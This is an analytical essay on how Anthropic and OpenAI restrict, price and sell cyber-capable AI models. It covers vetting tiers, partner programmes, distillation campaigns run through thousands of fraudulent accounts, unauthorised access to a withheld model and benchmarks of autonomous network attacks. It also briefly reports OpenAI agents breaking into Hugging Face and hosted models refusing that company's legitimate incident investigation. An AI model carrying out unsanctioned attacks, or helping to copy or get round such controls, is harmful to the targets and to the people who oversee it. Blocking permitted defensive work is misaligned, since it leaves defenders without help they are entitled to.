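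Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reported that, until June, approved organisations had mainly used OpenAI's cybersecurity models on systems they owned or had permission to test. That month, OpenAI started its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which let security companies use GPT-5.5, with trusted access, in what they sold to others. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced an expansion of the programme. Partners now included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco, IBM and several large consultancies, and they could apply for Daybreak Blue or Daybreak Red.

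OpenAI offers partners two arrangements. A partner can build the model into a product that returns only selected outputs, much as Claude Security does. Or the partner's trained staff can operate the model and give the customer the outcome, such as a penetration test report. The second arrangement can cover work that Claude Security can't do, including attacks on live systems with the owner's permission and help during a break-in.

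Some partners had no finished product in August. Cisco said it was "exploring" how to integrate the models, and the network company Akamai said it was looking forward to evaluating them. The list of partners therefore shows how many organisations OpenAI might reach this way, but it is weak evidence of how many it had already reached.

### Who checks the end customer?

OpenAI decides which security companies become partners. Each partner then works with its customers to set the limits of a job, such as which systems the partner's staff may attack. OpenAI says safeguards "can include" identity checks, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work. It doesn't say which are required, or whether the partner or OpenAI checks the customer's identity. The partner probably does most of the checking.

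A partner is often better able to check a customer. A company that has protected a hospital's network for years knows that the hospital is real and which systems belong to it. But the partner also earns money from the customers it checks, so it may be reluctant to turn new ones away. OpenAI helps partners build and test their products, including the safeguards, which lets it examine one product instead of thousands of users. Reviewing the product works less well for partner-run services, where each job has a different target.

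The partner's staff are also a risk, because they have the direct access to the model that customers lack. A dishonest employee could use it against a customer, as could a criminal who broke into the partner's account.

Neither company says in its announcements who would be liable for the damage if someone misused a partner's product. Their private contracts may settle this between the seller and the partner, but a victim would still have to work out which of them had been careless. If the partner bears most of the cost, the AI company has less reason to pay for strict checks. A contract that made both pay would give both a reason to look for misuse.

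### Why the seller wants partners and also competes with them

Vetting a small customer can cost nearly as much as vetting a large one. Suppose a security company has 1,000 small clients, and supplying each with the restricted functions would bring in a profit of 15 before vetting costs. If the AI company spent 20 vetting each client, it would lose 5,000. If it instead spent 500 vetting the security company and let that company keep half the profit, the AI company would make 7,000. This arrangement benefits society only if the security company already knows its clients well enough to spot an attacker among them.

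A company that sells results can also charge based on what the work is worth to the customer. Suppose a scan uses $200 of tokens and finds a flaw that would have cost the customer $50,000. The company would get $200 if it charged by the token, but it might be able to charge $5,000 for the repaired software.

Anthropic hasn't tried to capture this difference with Claude Security. It charges only for tokens, with no platform fee, although the service may also persuade companies to buy Enterprise plans and premium seats. Security companies that want to sell code scanning built on Claude will find that price hard to match, because they have to pay for the model and also cover their salespeople, support staff and profit.

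Anthropic has been open about selling both through its own product and through partners. *Claude Security is now in public beta* announced the company's own scanner, along with plans by CrowdStrike, Microsoft Security, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, TrendAI and Wiz to build Claude Opus 4.7 into their products. Customers could choose either route. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 in August, Claude Security had it that day, while the partners' tools would get it "soon". A company that supplies its competitors can give itself a head start this way, even if it has a good safety reason for testing the model in its own product first.

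Security companies have some protection. Claude Security reads source code, but it doesn't watch a company's network for intruders or send people to deal with them. Partners such as CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Accenture and PwC also work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they could move some of their business if one supplier treated them badly.

### What happened when a rival bought Cursor

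In August 2026, OpenAI threatened to cut off Cursor, a programming tool that lets users choose between models from several AI companies. Cursor bought OpenAI's general models, not its restricted functions, but a security company that builds on Mythos or Daybreak depends on its supplier in the same way.

SpaceX agreed in June to buy Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August, Shah and Kalia reported. SpaceX had already combined with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models. SpaceX wanted a programming agent to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Fortune (2026). The purchase made Anysphere, an OpenAI customer, part of a company that competes directly with OpenAI.

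On 28 August, OpenAI said it would end the contract and proposed 12 November as the last day. It gave its reasons in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI were now both part of SpaceX. OpenAI also said that more capable models made it more accountable for how customers used them, and that it would not give Cursor its upcoming Astra model. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel only for a limited time after a change of ownership, so it could not wait indefinitely to see how SpaceX behaved.

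*OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, pointed out that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. The xAI violation was distillation, in which xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train Grok. Cursor handles a large volume of model outputs on programming tasks, which would make good training data. IDC also noted that removing OpenAI's models from Cursor would strengthen Codex. OpenAI therefore had both a reasonable fear of copying and a commercial motive to withdraw its models, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

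Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Losing access would do much more harm to a security product built around a single restricted model.

Anthropic has treated customers differently in the same situation. It restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another programming tool, when OpenAI moved to buy that company, but it kept supplying Cursor after the SpaceX purchase. IDC suggested Anthropic's access to SpaceX's computing power as a plausible reason. If so, a customer's access can depend on business between its owner and its supplier that is unrelated to the customer's conduct.

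OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the deadline arrived instead of carrying out its threat, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that included Astra, as Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported. SpaceX had by then renamed Cursor to Grok Build. OpenAI said the agreement gave stronger protection over how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs. The companies did not disclose the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* noted that the new safeguards remained vague, and relayed unconfirmed speculation by TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public.

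The case still shows a risk for anyone who relies on a hosted model through another company. Cursor had 76 days' notice, which is not long to redesign a product. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), European rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

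OpenAI told Cursor's users that they could get around the planned cutoff by connecting their own API keys. A security company's clients would find this harder, because they would need their own approval for the restricted functions. A hospital could therefore lose part of its protection if someone bought its security supplier.

### How results compare with direct access

Experts lose the most when they can get only the results and can't use the model directly. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* advises treating Mythos 5's findings as leads that experienced professionals still need to confirm. One good way to confirm a flaw is to build an exploit and test it, but Claude Security customers can't ask Mythos to do that. Two scans of the same code can also return different results, and the user can't ask Mythos why the second one missed something.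 Programmers with no security training may prefer the scan because they wouldn't know what to ask.

| | Direct access | Claude Security | Security company's product or service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | An attacker who gets approved can ask for help with many stages of an attack | An attacker can look for flaws in any code they can copy, but can't ask Mythos for an exploit | Customers have little control over the model; the partner's staff and accounts become the main danger |
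| Usefulness to experts | High, because they can question the model and test flaws | Limited to findings about source code | Varies, from fixed outputs to full tests by the partner's experts |
| Reach | Applicants who pass the vetting | Enterprise customers, without security vetting | Clients of approved partners, including small ones |
| Seller's margin | Token revenue, minus the cost of vetting and monitoring each customer | Token revenue with lower vetting costs, and possibly more subscriptions | Lower vetting costs, but the partner keeps part of what the client pays |

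Claude Security reaches fewer people than its low vetting requirements would allow. In April, Anthropic said customers on its smaller Team and Max plans would get access soon, but in late November the service was still open only to Enterprise customers. Volunteers who maintain open-source software rarely have an Enterprise plan. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help these volunteers, so many of them will depend on someone else to run the scans and pass on the results.

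## What do the tiers cost, and where does the revenue come from?

Anthropic charges vetted defenders the same list price for Mythos as everyone else pays for Fable. It has kept the prices equal since launching the two versions in June, through both updates. On 9 November, it cut both prices by 20%, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The table below gives list prices per million tokens in 2026. The last column shows the cost of a hypothetical task, such as a long programming job, in which the model reads five million tokens and writes one million. The September prices come from Anthropic's price list. The prices for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, come from Finout, which sells software for tracking cloud costs.

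| When | Model | Input | Output | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | More than $20 | More than $100 | More than $200 |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | $10 | $50 | $100 |
| June | Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 | $50 |
| June | GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | $55 |
| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $100 |
| September | Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $50 |
| September | Sonnet 5 | $2 | $10 | $20 |
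| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $80 |
| November | The same two models in fast mode | $16 | $80 | $160 |

The figures for Mythos Preview are lower limits, because Anthropic said only that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost less than half as much. Finout puts the Mythos Preview price at about $30 and $150. The price for the first vetted customers fell by more than half in June, for a model that Anthropic described as comparable or somewhat stronger.

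The example assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, which isn't true in practice. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes and finish sooner. If Fable 5 needed half as many tokens as Opus 4.8 for the same job, the two would cost the same.

### The price cut that list prices hide

An AI agent works in steps, and at each step the model takes in everything it has read and done so far. Anthropic keeps this text in a processed form, called a cache, and charges much less to reread it. On a long task, this rereading can still cost as much as everything else combined.

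Suppose the agent in the example takes 500 steps and rereads an average of 200,000 tokens at each one, or 100 million in total. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September, Anthropic cut the charge for rereading by 75% but left the main prices alone. The new charge was $0.25 per million tokens, so the old one must have been $1. In November, it fell again, to $0.20. Leaving aside the small extra charge for storing the text, the whole task would have cost $200 on Fable 5, $125 on Fable 5.1 and $100 on Fable 5.2. The September change therefore saved this customer 37.5%, while the more widely reported November cut saved a further 20%.

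Anthropic also gives a 50% discount to customers who can wait for their answers. Fast mode doubles the price and generates text up to 2.5 times as fast, and vetted customers can use it with Mythos 5.2. If a search for flaws normally takes ten hours and costs $80, a company with an intruder on its network could get the results in as little as four hours for $160.

Anthropic charges Fable 5.2 customers 10% more if they require processing in the United States, but its list prices include no extra charge for a penetration testing firm that gets permission to write exploits.

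### What a customer pays after a fallback

When Fable 5's classifiers redirect a request to Opus 4.8, Anthropic charges Opus 4.8's price, according to Finout. Anthropic doesn't confirm this on its product pages, but charging Fable 5's full price for a weaker model the customer didn't choose would be hard to justify.

If Finout is right, a blocked request with 200,000 tokens of input and 40,000 of output cost $2 in June, when it fell back to Opus 4.8, instead of the $4 it would have cost on Fable 5. The same request would cost $3.20 on Fable 5.2, so the discount has shrunk to $1.20 unless Anthropic has also cut the price of Opus 4.8. Neither saving matters much to a professional. If the weaker answer adds even five minutes to a security engineer's work, the customer is probably worse off.

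Anthropic also loses little from this billing rule. If sessions with a fallback made up 5% of all use and ran entirely on Opus 4.8, Anthropic's revenue from Fable 5 would be 2.5% lower than if Fable had answered everything. The true loss is probably smaller, since many of those sessions also include answers from Fable, and Opus 4.8 presumably costs less to run. The bigger risk for Anthropic is that customers get tired of the interruptions and leave.

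### Why is there no premium for permission?

Versioning theory suggests that Anthropic should charge defenders more, but it may not bother because the vetted market is small. Project Glasswing had about 200 member organisations by June. If each had spent $1 million a year on Mythos 5 and accepted a 50% premium, Anthropic would have earned an extra $100 million a year. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. That is about $184 million a day, so the premium would have added just over half a day's revenue to the year.

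The market has grown since October, when Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants, but the argument still mostly holds. If 5,000 vetted customers each spent $200,000 a year, a 50% premium would bring in $500 million, or less than three days' revenue. That would matter to a company that had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but it's small enough that Anthropic could reasonably give it up to avoid looking as if it profits from danger.

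Credits are a weaker explanation. The $35 million in credits for open-source security comes from Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund. Anthropic earlier donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and gave credits to the open-source foundations in Glasswing. At November prices, $35 million would pay for about 437,000 of the $80 tasks in the table.

These credits make the model cheaper for people who could not otherwise afford it, but they don't explain why a bank pays the same for Mythos as for Fable. The credits make it easier to charge a premium, because Anthropic could raise the price for banks and use credits to protect volunteers from the increase, but it apparently hasn't done so.

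Anthropic may instead expect the restricted version to help sell the general one. If the Glasswing members' head start on repairs made the public release safer, it also made that release easier to justify to governments and customers. If Fable brought in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue (an invented share), releasing it one month earlier would be worth about $1.1 billion at the third-quarter rate, or 11 times the annual premium from the 200 Glasswing members.

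Vetted organisations can also be large customers for ordinary work. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If Mythos led a bank that spends $10 million a year on Claude to spend 10% more on general work, Anthropic would gain $1 million a year, as much as from a 50% surcharge on $2 million of Mythos use. A surcharge could annoy customers, so a company that wants their spending to grow this fast has good reason to avoid one.

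Equal list prices also don't prove that customers pay equal amounts. New model prices and contract discounts together reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). If Anthropic gave smaller discounts on Mythos than on Fable, customers would pay a premium for Mythos that the list prices don't show.

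Vetted customers also have costs beyond the bill. They have to prepare an application, control the devices their staff use and, for some tiers, arrange background checks. A firm that spent $100,000 a year on tokens and $20,000 on these requirements would in effect pay 20% more for access, but Anthropic would receive none of the extra. For a small testing firm, this added cost may be a bigger obstacle than the price of the tokens.

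The small market and the value of the general version together seem to me the best explanation, because both still applied when Anthropic cut the two prices by the same amount in November.

### When the cheaper model is better at hacking

Price is an unreliable guide to how dangerous a model is. On CyScenarioBench, a test of cybersecurity scenarios, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic sold only to vetted customers, scored 61.7%. Opus 5.5 belongs to a cheaper line of models. Its predecessor, Opus 5, cost half as much as Mythos 5.1.

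Anthropic requires verification for advanced cybersecurity work on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as on Mythos. A cheap model can be more useful to an attacker than its score suggests, because the attacker can afford to run it more often. Sonnet 5, the predecessor of Sonnet 5.5, cost a fifth as much as Mythos 5.1, so an attacker could make five attempts of the same length for the price of one. If Anthropic had put permission tiers only on its most expensive models, an attacker could have bought the better hacking tool without any checks.

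The scores are limited evidence because they come from Anthropic itself and one test can't cover every kind of attack. Anthropic also lists a score of 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but each company's models are tested on different tasks, so that score doesn't show that GPT-6 Cyber is worse at hacking than Opus 5.5. Comparing Anthropic's own models is more useful.

In November, Mythos 5.2 cost 20% less than Mythos 5.1 but scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, almost 15 percentage points higher. Anthropic bases its prices on what general customers will pay and what the model costs to run, and neither has much to do with how much harm an attacker could do. The permission rules therefore have to keep up with each new model's capability, whatever its price.

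### What the companies earn

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish revenue by permission tier. In October, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, and amended it in November. According to press accounts of these filings, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months, and about 250 had each brought in at least $10 million. Some of these customers surely use Mythos, but outsiders can't tell what share of their spending goes to it.

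Anthropic's total revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third, equivalent to about $68 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue is less certain because the figures come from unnamed sources. In October, one of them told Reuters that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. In late September, Axios had already put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, so the two reports may define revenue differently.

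The same source said OpenAI had told investors that growth accelerated after it launched Astra. OpenAI released Astra with strict cybersecurity safeguards, so this suggests that a general model can sell well with its most dangerous functions blocked. But OpenAI was trying to raise money at the time, so it had a reason to make the launch sound successful.

### What the restrictions cost

The credits and the vetting are cheap for a company of this size. The $35 million fund and the $4 million in donations together equal about five hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it gives away computing rather than cash. If reviewing one application takes $2,000 of staff time, reviewing 10,000 would cost $20 million, or less than three hours of revenue.

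Running the classifiers could cost more, because a company that checks every request has to pay for checking the harmless ones too. Anthropic spent $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. If the classifiers accounted for 1% of that, they would have cost $100 million in three months. The real share isn't public, and much of the $10 billion presumably went to training new models.

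Lost sales are probably the largest cost. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company swung back to an operating loss. Its revenue growth fell from about 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributed the slowdown partly to Fable's data retention rule, along with unpopular Opus models, strong competition from Astra and possibly the summer season.

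Nobody outside the company can separate these causes. But each percentage point of growth was worth about $116 million that quarter, so if the rule slowed growth by just one point, it cost three times as much as the Defender Advantage Fund.

Delays can be just as expensive. If Astra raised OpenAI's revenue by 10% from $50 billion a year, each week that OpenAI held it back would have cost about $96 million in sales. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, The Indian Express reported. The cost of that delay is harder to estimate because the model had no customers yet.

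### Revenue from customers who break the rules

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers violating its terms, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If that share applies to the $33.24 billion it earned in the first nine months, these customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Mint says the violators probably include other AI companies that used Claude's answers to train their own models.

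Enforcing the rules would put this large sum at risk. Anthropic warned investors that tighter enforcement could affect its revenue and growth, EconoTimes reported. Profit would fall by less than revenue, because the company would no longer have to serve the customers it lost. It could use that computing capacity for other customers or rent less of it.

Anthropic has a stronger commercial reason to stop distillation than to stop hacking, because a rival that copies Claude can take Anthropic's future customers, while the damage from a cyberattack falls mostly on others. The 5% to 7% figure doesn't show how much came from would-be hackers, and a few of them could do great harm while spending too little to change that figure.

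### Did a shortage of computers lead to the restrictions?

An AI company short of computing capacity might limit access and call the decision a safety measure. Anthropic was short of capacity, and it rented $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones. In its amended filing, it named these contracts as a main cause of its third-quarter operating loss.

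Anthropic was open about its limited capacity when it launched Fable 5, saying demand would be very high and hard to predict. It included the model in the Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise subscriptions until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to buy usage credits unless capacity allowed an extension. Customers who paid by the token had full access from the start. Anthropic promised to put Fable back into the subscriptions once it had enough capacity, and by November it offered Fable 5.2 on its paid plans.

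Charging by the token makes sense for a company that is short of computers. A subscriber who pays a flat $100 a month, say, could run five of the $100 tasks in the table and use $500 worth of tokens. Per-token pricing makes customers consider whether a task is worth the cost, and it brings in money to rent more capacity.

Saving computing doesn't explain the permission tiers. Fable and Mythos run on the same weights, so a token should cost about the same to produce on either. If Anthropic wanted to save computing, it would restrict the longest tasks, but it advertises Fable 5.2 for jobs that last for days and use hundreds of agents, while blocking short questions about exploits that would cost a few cents to answer. Falling back to Opus may save a little computing, but not enough to be worth the complaints it causes.

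Scarce capacity could have mattered more in April, when Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public and charged more than twice what it later charged for Fable 5. Both decisions would have reduced demand. But a company that was only short of capacity could have sold the model to the highest bidders. Anthropic instead chose organisations that maintain critical software and turned away others that would have paid the same price.

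The company said it needed stronger safeguards before it could release a model with these abilities to everyone. Two months later, it had both new classifiers and a much lower price. The lower price suggests that the model had become cheaper to run, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether the classifiers or the lower running cost mattered more.

### Is the danger a sales pitch?

A company can also attract attention by saying that its model is too dangerous to release. To a security firm, the claim is close to an advertisement for a model that finds flaws other tools miss. Anthropic had a particular reason to want attention in 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares.

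The prospectus gives this explanation only limited support. In its first risk factor, Anthropic warned that its models had behaved in unintended ways and might take harmful actions that nobody directed. But companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning needn't be a boast. Thezvi, who read the document closely, thought Anthropic played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal company. If the danger were mainly a pitch to investors, one would expect Anthropic to emphasize it.

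Anthropic probably welcomed the publicity from the restrictions, but they were an expensive way to get it, and publicity doesn't explain why they were so strict. Anthropic could have made the same claims about Mythos and then released Fable with light blocks that few customers noticed. Instead, it blocked nearly all biology questions for about two months and imposed a retention rule that put off regulated companies.

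Anthropic's share sale, which raised $81.3 billion in November, also gave it a commercial reason to take safety seriously. If a widely reported attack using Fable had cut the share price by 5% before the sale, the same shares would have raised about $4 billion less, or 40 times the yearly premium Anthropic might have charged its Glasswing members.

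## How long can a company keep a capability scarce?

Blocking a dangerous function protects the public only while attackers can't get the same function from another supplier. Any extra income the seller earns from being the only supplier also depends on others not catching up. But the protection and the income can end at different times. If OpenAI offers vetted defenders a hacking model as good as Anthropic's, Anthropic loses its exclusive product, but attackers still have to get past one company's checks. The public loses its protection once a supplier without such checks catches up.

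A seller can keep offering scarce capabilities by releasing better models. Suppose suppliers without checks always trail by five months. The seller then always has something they can't offer, but attackers still get each capability it restricts five months later, so their tools keep improving.

### Rivals caught up within weeks on one test

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to full takeover, and would take human experts about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

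Small improvements in reliability make a large difference on a test like this. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model with a 96.3% chance of success at each step would finish about 30% of the time, and one with a 98.4% chance would finish about 60% of the time. A rival that seems far behind can therefore catch up suddenly.

The simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

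AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models with confidence, since a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, after just a few weeks, Anthropic was no longer the only company with a model that could finish the test.

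On 2 June, after GPT-5.5's result, Anthropic predicted that "many other AI companies" would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. That forecast is consistent with one rival succeeding earlier, and OpenAI restricted its own hacking functions. But one rival is enough to give a vetted security firm a choice of supplier, so Anthropic's commercial advantage was at risk much sooner than the forecast might suggest.

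### How far behind are open-weight models?

A company that publishes a model's weights can't vet the people who download them. Using outside data, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones overall. For hacking skills, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

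For each open model, AISI found an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched February's Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks that test separate skills. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks to test models on.

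This method measures how long ago closed models could do what open models can do now, but it can't show how long open models will take to match Mythos Preview, which made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. Even if an open model takes four months to match February's best closed model, matching April's best could take longer.

A later test of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, gives some idea of how long a company can keep a capability scarce. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran the test with AISI. The table compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and the leading US models, using results CAISI had published by 12 August and a score for the US models from the news site The Decoder. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. At the last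 stage, the attacker can run any code on the target.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken to the last stage, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 |

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in 10 attempts, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its average of 17 steps is closer to Opus 4.6's average than to Mythos Preview's, and Opus 4.6 came out about five months before Kimi K3. The gap with Mythos Preview was larger in exploit writing, where Kimi K3 never reached the last stage. That helps the permission tiers, since exploit writing is one of the functions that Anthropic and OpenAI guard most closely. In mid-August, four months after Mythos Preview appeared, the best open-weight model in these tests still couldn't replace it for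 an attacker who needed new exploits.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. TechInformed reported that Moonshot has since released the weights, so it can't withdraw the model. Kimi K3 is too large for a home computer because its weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, which would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. But a criminal group could rent the machines, and open models can be very cheap to run. AISI estimated that an attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. DeepSeek's model is weaker, but an attacker could try 71 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. On a real network, though, each failed attempt might alert the defenders.

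### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can save time through distillation, which means training its own model on answers from the seller's model. AI companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor that does it without permission gets the benefit of expensive research for little more than the price of the tokens.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. If each exchange used 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, 16 million exchanges would have cost $480,000 at Opus's list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Long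 programming tasks use many more tokens, but even ten times that sum would be small for a company building a frontier model.

Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, because a single request usually seems harmless. Anyone might ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst, but tens of thousands of variations on that request, sent from hundreds of accounts with coordinated timing, suggest that somebody is collecting training data. Anthropic also uses technical records to link accounts, and shares warning signs with other AI companies and cloud providers.

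Detection makes copying slower and more expensive. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so if Anthropic had closed each one after 100, the copiers would have needed about 160,000 accounts for the same total. But resellers replace closed accounts, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once, mixing the copiers' requests with those of other customers. Stricter detection would also catch more companies that send large numbers of similar requests for honest reasons.

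A seller also can't recover answers that a copier already has. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, but only after millions of exchanges. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. So even a model's newest improvements may stay exclusive only briefly.

According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic has since attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese labs, but the disclosures don't show how much of China's progress comes from copying. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's report, puts one Alibaba campaign at 151 million exchanges and mentions labs buying users' transcripts from resellers. If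 that is right, some of the copied conversations may have been real customers' work, which a search for suspicious requests would not flag.

Anthropic has an interest in attributing its rivals' progress to copying. It supports export controls on advanced chips, and argues that people wrongly take Chinese labs' rapid progress as evidence that the controls don't work. This is a reason to be careful with claims about how much the copying helped, though it doesn't make the account figures false.

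Blocks on the general version should make its dangerous functions harder to copy than its other skills, because a copier who asks Fable for exploits gets answers from a weaker model, or none. Anthropic said Moonshot targeted reasoning, programming, data analysis and the use of software tools, and did not list exploit writing. This would fit Kimi K3's weak exploit results, and The Decoder suggested in a headline that distillation might explain them. Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on exploits. A copier with a vetted account could collect the missing answers, so a vetting mistake could help someone build an uncontrolled model as well as carry out a single attack.

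### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Outsiders can also get into the restricted model itself. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company had no indication that the activity had spread further.

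Anthropic had withheld the model from the public, but Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a group of outsiders still had access about two weeks after the announcement. Bloomberg's source said the group used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the claim of access but couldn't show everything the group had done with the model.

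This leak gave people access to the model, but the weights stayed on the host's servers, so Anthropic could end the leak by closing the route and could check its records for misuse. If somebody had stolen the weights, the restriction would have failed permanently.

Leaks also become more likely as a programme grows. If each organisation had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, a programme with 50 members would have about a 39% chance of at least one leak in a year, and one with 200 members about 87%. The seller can lower each member's risk with security keys and controlled devices, but it can't expect to keep every outsider out if it gives thousands of defenders access.

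### When strict blocks send defenders elsewhere

Customers who can't get a function from the seller may find a supplier with no controls. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, its staff had to work out what the attacking agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the material to commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code.

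Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. Running the model there also kept the attackers' data and the stolen passwords inside the company. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two companies made contact. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identified the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable, but Hugging Face did not name them.

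Hugging Face's business is based on open models, so it had the skills to switch quickly and a commercial reason to publicise the result. It said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised testing a locally run model before an emergency. SANS, which trains security professionals, also recommended having a local model for investigations. Small companies without suitable hardware may struggle to follow this advice.

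A seller that blocks some of a customer's requests may lose other business from that customer too. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on Claude, including $50,000 on security work. If Claude blocks the security work and the company buys servers to run an open model instead, it may start using them for other tasks. If it moved a fifth of its remaining work, Anthropic would lose another $190,000 a year, nearly four times what the security work brought in. Anthropic also couldn't see how the company used the open model, so it wouldn't notice if an employee or a thief misused it.

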